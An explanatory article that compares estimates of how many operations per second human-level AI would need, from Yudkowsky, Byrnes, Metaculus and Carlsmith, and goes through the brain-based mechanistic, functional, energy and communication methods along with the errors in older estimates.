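# How much computing speed general intelligence needs: estimates, errors and uncertainty

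## What is being estimated and in what units

Since at least the 1950s, scientists and engineers have tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to think as well as a person. Forecasters use these estimates to guess when machines of human ability might arrive. The estimates also matter to governments, because a machine that needs a warehouse of specialised chips is much easier to monitor than one that runs on a gaming PC.

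*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives two estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, guessed that a superintelligence could probably get human-speed general intelligence out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982 that does one or two million additions a second. The median answer from 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second.

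Some of this gap comes from real disagreement about how minds work, but a good part of it comes from people using the same unit to answer different questions.

### Units

An operation is one elementary arithmetic or logical step of a computer, such as an addition. Most estimates count floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Because the estimates range widely, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude higher than one of 10¹⁴, or a thousand times as large.

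A processor works in step with a timing signal, and its clock rate is the number of times that signal ticks per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A megahertz (MHz) is a million ticks per second and a gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. The clock rate alone does not determine how many operations a processor does per second, because processors differ in how much they do per tick. A 286 needed about seven ticks for one addition, while a modern graphics chip does tens of thousands of operations per tick because it has thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. Throughput is the total number of operations per second, including simultaneous ones, and FLOP/s is a measure of throughput.

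High throughput helps only with work that can be split into parts and done simultaneously. Suppose a thousand clerks have to add a million pairs of numbers. Each clerk takes a thousand pairs, and the office finishes in a thousandth of the time one clerk would need. Now suppose they have to square a number, keep the last six digits, square those, and repeat this a million times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so 999 clerks sit idle. Operations that must be done in sequence for this reason are called serial steps. A machine can have very high throughput and still be only mediocre at serial steps.

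Memory sets two further limits, capacity and bandwidth. Memory capacity is the number of bytes a computer can store, and one byte is enough for a letter of English text. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a processor can fetch from its memory. The RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card for gamers, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but fetches only about 10¹² bytes per second, so it can do about 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that needed a new byte for every operation would leave the card's arithmetic units idle almost all the time.

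*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats the omission of memory and bandwidth as a key limitation of any estimate in FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that they don't show which actual computers could match the brain.

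The machines below recur in the debate.

| Machine | Clock rate | Operations per second | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel 286 (1982) | 12.5 MHz | about 1 to 2 million, on whole numbers | 16 MB at most |
| Home computer of 1995 (Intel Pentium) | about 100 MHz | up to about 10⁸ FLOP/s | typically 8 to 16 MB |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) | about 2.5 GHz | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 24 GB |
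| Nvidia H100 data-centre chip (2022) | about 1.8 GHz | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 80 GB |

These figures are rounded, and those for the later machines are peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. The 286 row uses the fastest version on Intel's data sheet. That chip had no floating-point hardware, so a companion chip did the arithmetic, taking 100 to 200 clock ticks per operation. The two Nvidia rows are not quite comparable, because the H100 figure is for less precise numbers, which take less circuitry to multiply. Nvidia has since released faster data-centre chips. Prices have also fallen. In 2020 Carlsmith gave the speed of a data-centre chip costing roughly $10,000 as about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and two years later the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, was nearly as fast.

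From the 286 to the RTX 4090, clock rate rose about 200-fold, while throughput rose about 50-million-fold. Nearly all the growth came from performing more operations in parallel. So if thinking is mostly serial, these machines show far less relevant progress than if it can be split into many parallel tasks.

### Best program, first program, training

People use the phrase "the computation that general intelligence needs" for at least three different amounts.

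Yudkowsky's guess about the 286 is an estimate of the least computation that could suffice with the best possible program, written by a superintelligence. For human programmers, he suggested that a 1995 home computer might eventually be enough, after perhaps centuries of work. Nobody can test such claims directly, because no one has written the programs.

The first system that works will almost certainly need much more computing speed than the best possible one, because its builders will stop at a design that succeeds and make it more efficient later. Byrnes and the Metaculus crowd both estimate the needs of a system somewhere between these two. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that one PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough three years after the method has become widely known. The crowd's median applies five years after the first demonstration.

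Byrnes considers the objection that only the first systems matter, because they will have changed the world before later ones arrive, and that these first systems may barely fit on the largest existing computer clusters. He replies that people do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a startup might find a much better method and take it to human level on the hardware it has. The strongest language models so far have come from companies with enormous clusters, which supports the objection. But this is weak evidence about the method Byrnes has in mind, which nobody has found yet.

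Training a system means adjusting it, usually over a huge number of examples, until it performs well. Running the trained system requires a certain rate of computing, in FLOP/s, but training it requires a total amount, in FLOP, which a slow machine can supply if it has long enough. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

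It is unclear what this ratio would be for a general intelligence. Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a competent engineer at age twenty takes about twenty times the computation that the engineer's brain performs in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. The two figures differ by seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes admits that he has no good explanation. He mentions one possibility, that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years but people make do with a couple of decades because they die. He thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

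If a gaming PC can run a general intelligence, the ratio affects who could train one. A modest number of gaming PCs could do it if the human ratio holds, but only large organisations could if Karnofsky's does, though anybody who got a copy could run it.

### What counts as general intelligence

An estimate also depends on what the machine must be able to do. The target is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note that people who use the term often disagree about its definition. Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that humans are general.

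Some definitions are exams. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, copies one that Metaculus users devised. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same questions of a machine and three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students, and everyone may use the internet. Another Metaculus definition, quoted on the reference site Longterm Wiki, is closer to a test of broad, ordinary competence. It includes a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine, and it also requires general skill with a robot body.

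Byrnes instead requires a machine that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science and game theory. Very few people could meet that standard, and he considers the Metaculus test much easier.

The harder target has the smaller estimate. Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative ceiling for it, about three and a half orders of magnitude below the crowd's median for the easier test. He tentatively suggests that a scaled-up language model with few new ideas in it might pass a two-hour exam by brute force, and that such a model could be huge. He thinks a machine on von Neumann's level would require important new ideas, which would also let it run with little computation. A higher bar can only raise the computation that any one program needs, but a different program may meet the higher bar with less. An estimate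 therefore means little unless its author says which kind of program it is for.

A single question can mix several kinds of estimate. Aguirre (2019), in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, asked Metaculus forecasters to estimate the computing power used for any of three achievements: a full emulation of a brain, a machine that passes a strong Turing test, or a machine at parity with humans. Emulating a brain cell by cell could easily need thousands of times more computation than running a program written to pass the test, but forecasters have to give one answer that covers both.

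The estimate also depends on how fast the machine must think. Aguirre's question requires about human speed. Byrnes separately gives an 85% probability that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 will run a human-level machine at a fifth of human speed or better. Running at a fifth of human speed takes only a fifth of the FLOP/s but just as much memory.

### The brain as an upper bound

Nobody knows how to derive the minimum from theory, so most estimates start from the human brain, the one system that certainly works. However much computation the brain performs is enough to produce human intelligence, so the minimum is no higher than that. An amount claimed to be enough is called an upper bound.

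Carlsmith compares the reasoning to planning a bridge by looking at an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for the new one, but the count doesn't show how many fewer would also be enough. If the old bridge is made of steel, the planner must first work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because neurons do not perform FLOPs, and much of the uncertainty comes from the conversion.

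The bound is also conditional, because a computer as fast as the brain will match it only if somebody knows a program about as efficient as the brain's. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, but he adds that such software may be very hard to create.

Byrnes describes two views about whether programs will need less computation than the brain to do the same things. One is that they should eventually need far less, because evolution never selected people for writing code or inventing technology. The other is that they should need far more for a long time, because evolution has finely tuned the brain's machinery. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, but he also doubts that the savings will be large. He thinks leaving out smell and other irrelevant functions might save a factor of two. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted,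 expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and take up most of its resources. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* similarly argues that brains get an enormous amount done per cycle of their slow circuits. If either is right, the brain's total computation is a fair estimate of the minimum needed, as well as an upper bound.

A claimed upper bound can be false, or it can be correct but so far above the true requirement that it is almost useless. Byrnes gives an example of the second problem from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console released in 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. In the 1990s, emulators good enough to play its games ran on 25 MHz PCs. A programmer who later set out to reproduce the hardware exactly had trouble reaching full speed on a 3 GHz PC. Someone who had seen only the exact version might have concluded that 3 GHz is about enough to play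 the games. That would have been correct as an upper bound, but more than a hundred times too high as an estimate of the speed needed.

The research group Epoch AI tries to correct for this kind of error in its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates the computation needed to train large models to imitate human reasoning. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound because somebody may find a method that needs less computation, so it moves the whole range of estimates towards 10²⁵ FLOP. Each estimate keeps five sevenths of its distance from that point, measured in powers of ten, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The size of the correction is a judgement and assumes that today's general approach to AI stays dominant.

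A bound is false if the amount it gives turns out not to be enough. The conversion from neurons to FLOPs may have left out something the brain relies on, or the hardware may be poorly suited to the work. Byrnes counts roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second in the brain (a synaptic event is one electrical pulse of a neuron arriving at one connection to another neuron) and allows about one FLOP for each. A commenter on his essay accepts the count but objects that each neuron connects to only a few of the others. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full tables of numbers, so most of their work would go into multiplying zeros, and the total would be about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes answers that a program need not copy the brain's wiring, because what an adult knows would fit into a far smaller space than the wiring takes up. The commenter denies that the smaller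 version would need so little computing to run.

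## Counting the brain's operations

Byrnes's count of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second is in the middle of a range that Carlsmith arrived at in 2020 after consulting more than thirty experts. Carlsmith multiplied three numbers to turn synaptic events into FLOP/s, and most older estimates of the brain's computing speed use a version of the same calculation. He calls this the mechanistic method because it estimates how much arithmetic it would take to copy the brain's low-level mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks.

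### The basic multiplication

A neuron collects signals from other neurons and fires a spike when its voltage passes a threshold. The spike travels down a long fibre that branches to thousands of synapses. At each synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of the change depends on the synapse's strength, which modellers call its weight.

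The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event.

One FLOP is enough if all that matters about a spike is that it shifts the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, because a computer can model that by adding the synapse's weight to a running total. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Most of the studies he cites put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. The figure of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated synapses. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, budgets 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds,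 and at least 10 more for learning.

Multiplying the factors' lowest values gives 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying their highest values gives 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith admits he had no principled way of choosing the ends of these ranges.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. This may take about as many updates as there are spikes arriving at synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The computing needed then depends on the model of the neuron. The simple units in today's artificial neural networks need about 1 FLOP per update, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain at a hundred updates a second. A more lifelike model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about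 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which follow the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, take 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley level of detail more than the brain's tasks require, so including neuron firing does not change his range.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. The simplest biological rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The method used to train most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some of the brain's changes are too rare to affect the total much. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks.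 Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event probably covers learning too, but he counts this among his largest uncertainties.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would do 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which at one FLOP each is at or above the top of the range. The commenter who objected that Byrnes's program would spend its time multiplying zeros was making the same point about hardware. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem that better chips could reduce. That seems right in principle, but it means that his figures can be too low for the chips people own.

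### Peak firing rates mistaken for averages

Several older estimates got the firing rate wrong. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries an average of about 100 signals a second, at about 5 bits per signal. He counted each bit as an operation and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ connections, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

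Researchers have driven some human neurons in slices of tissue to more than 300 spikes a second. But in living animals, most of the recordings that Carlsmith reviews show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in part of a cat's visual cortex hardly fire at all.

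The brain's energy supply gives a separate check on the average firing rate, because every spike uses energy. Peter Lennie (2003) estimated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose all his assumptions to underestimate the energy each spike uses, the figure rose to 0.94. He estimated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin (2001) used a higher average of 4 spikes per second in another well-known energy budget for brain tissue. Experts can therefore reasonably differ by a factor of ten or more about the average, but all these figures are far below 100.

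A neuron is silent most of the time, so counting its connections as always working at their maximum rate overestimates the brain's operations. Kurzweil did roughly this in 2005, when he noted that a connection resets in about five milliseconds and counted it as working 200 times a second. Multiplying arithmetic units by clock rate gives a chip's peak throughput, because every unit can do something on every tick, but a neuron has no clock that makes it fire at every opportunity.

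The table shows how much the assumed spike rate matters. It includes two other estimates of the same kind, by Ralph Merkle (1989) and Robert Freitas (1996), who both assumed 10 spikes a second. The last column gives each total recalculated at one spike a second, the top of the range that Carlsmith uses.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per spike | Total per second | Total at 1 spike per second |
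| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Freitas 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1/64 | about 10¹² | about 10¹¹ |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | about 10¹⁷ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ | about 10¹⁷ |

Using a rate of 1 spike a second instead of 100 lowers the total by a factor of 100, and using 0.1 lowers it by a factor of 1,000. The first change alone reduces Kurzweil's 1999 figure to 10¹⁴, the same as Byrnes's.

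Bostrom described his figure of 100 per second as the average frequency of signals in the brain, which is wrong. The older totals could still describe the computing speed needed by a program that updates every synapse 100 or 200 times a second whether or not a spike arrives, and such a program might exist.

Even with the firing rate corrected, the estimates differ because they use different conversions from spikes to operations. Freitas treated each spike as one bit and then divided by 64, since the supercomputers of his day worked on 64 bits at once. Bostrom treated each spike as five bits and counted every bit as an operation. These choices, which reflect no disagreement about the brain, make Bostrom's count 320 times Freitas's for the same number of spikes.

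### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started from a part of the nervous system whose job he thought computers could already do. He worked out how much computation the job took and scaled the result up to the size of the whole brain, which let him avoid counting synapses. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of what we see. It sends its results to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec took each fibre to signal an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that a computer needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. He assumed that the retina does this ten times a second, since people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that. A million fibres times 100 calculations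 times 10 per second gives 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina.

In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and in 1997 he put the figure at about 10¹⁴. If the retina performs 10⁹ operations a second, the brain is ten thousand times as fast as the retina by the first estimate and a hundred thousand times as fast by the second.

No way of choosing that multiplier is obviously correct. By Moravec's figures the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, but Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina's weight is twenty times Moravec's, which would cut the ratio to under 4,000. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and perhaps 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Applied to Moravec's 10⁹, these ratios give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Moravec preferred to compare mass and volume, arguing that the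 retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has worked with Bostrom on brain simulation, replied that the two tissues are built too differently for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons.

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It is specialised for one set of tasks, probably changes less with experience, and sends signals almost entirely in one direction, whereas the cortex has many feedback loops. These differences could make an estimate based on the retina too low. Moravec argued that his estimate was probably too high, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina has probably evolved to do more computation than average brain tissue.

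A more serious problem is that the retina does more than Moravec included. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to enormous changes in brightness, and suppresses its output while the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that retinas send out. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks, one fitted to salamander cells and one to primate cells, need about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each output fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. At those rates, the retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the brain 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

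Carlsmith treats these high figures as weak evidence, because nobody designed the networks to minimise computation and predicting every spike may be harder than seeing. He points out that the salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process an image 50 pixels square. A program called EfficientNet-B2 uses about half as much to sort ten much larger colour images a second, each into one of a thousand categories, about as accurately as a person. Sorting images must require some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and much that the retina doesn't do.

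He also uses EfficientNet-B2 for his own estimate based on the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. The program needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. He supposes that fully matching human recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Less and more demanding assumptions give figures from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the inputs very made-up, which seems fair because nobody knows what fraction of the visual cortex is devoted to naming objects, or whether the question makes sense. In mice, for instance, movement affects the same visual cortex neurons that respond to images.

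AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published figures, includes a similar exercise by the engineer Eric Drexler. He compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that seem to do similar work, and concluded that a machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the basic functional capacity of the human brain.

### Energy and communication

The other two methods are meant to work without knowing what the brain's parts are doing. One uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy a machine must use to erase one bit of information. Ordinary FLOPs erase bits, so the principle limits how many a computer can do with a given amount of energy. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit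 arithmetic, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer multiplies numbers the way present chips do.

The brain doesn't work by doing FLOPs, so this is not a firm ceiling. In theory, a machine can also do very complicated calculations while erasing almost no information, so low energy use does not strictly rule out a lot of computation. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the requirement is far below the limit. He is most persuaded by their argument that the brain's hardware probably uses much more energy than the theoretical minimum on each useful step.

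The fourth method estimates the brain's computation from its communication, meaning how much information it can move and how far. A machine with plenty of arithmetic but little communication would have idle processors, so the amount of one can be used to estimate how much of the other is worth having. Christiano loosely estimated the brain's communication and judged it comparable or inferior to that of the V100, a data-centre chip that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the V100, it needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

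AI Impacts reached a much higher figure by a similar route. In a standard test, supercomputers search a large random network and are scored by how many links they follow per second. Eight supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic speed for each link they followed per second. Treating a synaptic event as following one link, AI Impacts estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second, which corresponds to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

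This method is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because the links it counts are synaptic events. The difference is that it assigns over 500 FLOP to each event instead of 1 to 100. The higher figure comes from machines built mainly for heavy arithmetic. There is little reason to expect the brain to have the same ratio of arithmetic to links, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether it does.

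| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | synaptic events and firing decisions | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | edge and motion detection | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina networks | prediction of the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | 20 watts and Landauer's principle | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
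| Communication | the V100, or eight supercomputers | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. He judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, which is in the middle of that method's range, measured in powers of ten. He gives less than a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s, roughly the energy limit for 8-bit arithmetic. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may favour low figures.

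### How much a single neuron computes

The best argument for a much higher figure comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did. Simple models leave out these effects and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up.

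David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) measured this complexity by asking how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cell from the cortex and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each did this accurately. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from these receptors.

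Carlsmith, working from the preprint of this study, estimates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, two million times his middle figure of 10¹⁵. This multiplication is somewhat misleading, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses each. But counting only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex still gives a few times 10²⁰.

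A better reply is that imitating a thing can take far more computation than the thing usefully performs. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also say that a much smaller network might do as well as theirs, so their result is an upper bound. As a direct test, they propose teaching a single living neuron a task their network could learn, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano is very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

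Simpler models also do fairly well. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the output of a detailed neuron model. It explained 94% of the variation, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the report, gave a general reason to expect this. Dendrites form a tree, which cannot have more branch points than inputs.

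Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each more complicated step takes 10. Adding up the inputs and determining whether the neuron fires requires 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs first, and the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Even a complicated step for every input would raise the total only to about eleven times the original 1,010.

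This argument is weaker than it first appears, because it compares two programs that both process every input at every step. The mechanistic estimate is lower than either, since it counts only the spikes that arrive. At one spike per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike each millisecond, which requires 1 FLOP. Updating a hundred branches in that millisecond would take about 1,100 FLOP. That comes to about 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ for the brain, which is at the top of the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dendrites would push the total far beyond that only if they were much more complicated than a tree of simple steps.

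Chemistry is another possible source of hidden computation. Besides the fast signals at synapses, neurons release larger molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and change how groups of cells behave. Inside each cell, chains of reactions switch genes on and off and help store memories. The brain also has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of the non-neuronal cells respond to signals and influence them.

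The usual reply is that these processes are too slow, too diffuse or too rare to add much to the brain's computation. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of the larger signalling molecules, and reactions inside the cell often take seconds or minutes. One study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if such cells did most of the computing.

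But slow processes can take a lot of computation to simulate. The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that fast and slow processes in the nervous system constantly affect each other. If a program had to update thousands of chemical quantities as often as it updates voltages, their slowness would not reduce the computation needed. Carlsmith still expects the chemistry to add little, mainly because most neuroscientists treat it as secondary. He concedes that they may do so partly because their instruments measure spikes much better than molecules.

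### Reasons for a lower figure

Byrnes argues that even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than necessary, because a program could use fewer synapses than the brain has, do simpler arithmetic for each event, and run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out.

There is some evidence that the brain represents information with more redundancy than a computer would need. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to compensate by having many of them represent the same quantity, so that their errors average out. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables describe most of the activity. A computer makes almost no errors, so it could store each variable once. The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, and their neurons might show more varied activity if the tasks were harder.

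People born without a cerebellum provide only limited evidence about how much of the brain's computation intelligence needs. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one reportedly have nearly normal intelligence, though others are badly impaired. Leaving it out would reduce the computation by much less than 80%, because it makes up only about a tenth of the brain's volume and most of its neurons have few synapses. People without a cerebellum also tend to have trouble controlling their movements, so it is needed for some of what people do.

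The arithmetic at each synapse might also take less computation than one FLOP. Some researchers think certain synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths, and adding numbers with so few possible values takes much less circuitry than a standard FLOP. Synapses also fail at random, and many transmit fewer than half of the spikes that reach them. If this randomness is only noise, a program can leave it out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, considers it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in some more complicated way.

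Running the brain's method directly, rather than simulating its biology, could save the most computation. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think its membrane currents in effect multiply two quantities by adding their logarithms. Simulating those currents takes many operations, but a program that needs only the product can compute it with one multiplication.

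Computer chips show how far the mechanistic method can overestimate. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock rate of about 10⁹ Hz, so somebody who knew nothing about computers and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its speed at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Programmers have actually simulated every transistor of one chip, the 6502, a 1970s processor that ran at about 1 MHz. The simulation ran a thousand times slower than the original chip, on a computer with a clock rate about a thousand times higher.

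We don't know whether a synapse is more like a transistor or an arithmetic unit on a chip. The mechanistic estimate could be far too high if a synapse is like a transistor, or too low if synapses contain important machinery of their own. Better recordings might not settle the matter soon. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything, and the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

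Carlsmith finds the arguments that less than 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough more convincing than the arguments that more is needed. But he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that nothing smaller would do. Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s seems a reasonable estimate if neurons are roughly as simple as most computational neuroscientists assume, but it is harder to accept as the very conservative upper limit he considers it. The same count of synapses and spikes gives up to 10¹⁵ events a second, and even a few extra FLOP per event would raise the total further.

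### Simulating the brain's parts

Some people want to scan a particular brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce that person, which researchers call whole brain emulation. Estimates of the computing speed this needs are much higher than estimates for matching the brain's abilities, and people often quote them as if they applied to AI in general.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much computing speed a brain emulation would need at different levels of detail. AI Impacts reports the figures for the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible, and Carlsmith gives the two extremes.

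| What the program simulates | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electric currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

All of these figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for individual neurons doesn't fit the method used for the others, which would have given 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10¹⁵ synapses at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second). This calculation also shows why emulation seems to need so much computing even at this fairly simple level. The program updates every synapse every millisecond, although a real synapse may receive a spike only once a second or less.

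The Super Nintendo emulators that Byrnes describes differed in the same way. The fast ones reproduced what the games needed, while the slow one reproduced the hardware. An AI that can do a person's job only has to be the first kind of program, so 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s is a poor guide to what it would require. But the programmers of the fast emulators could run the games and see at once whether a shortcut had broken anything. Neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for, so they can't tell which shortcuts are safe.

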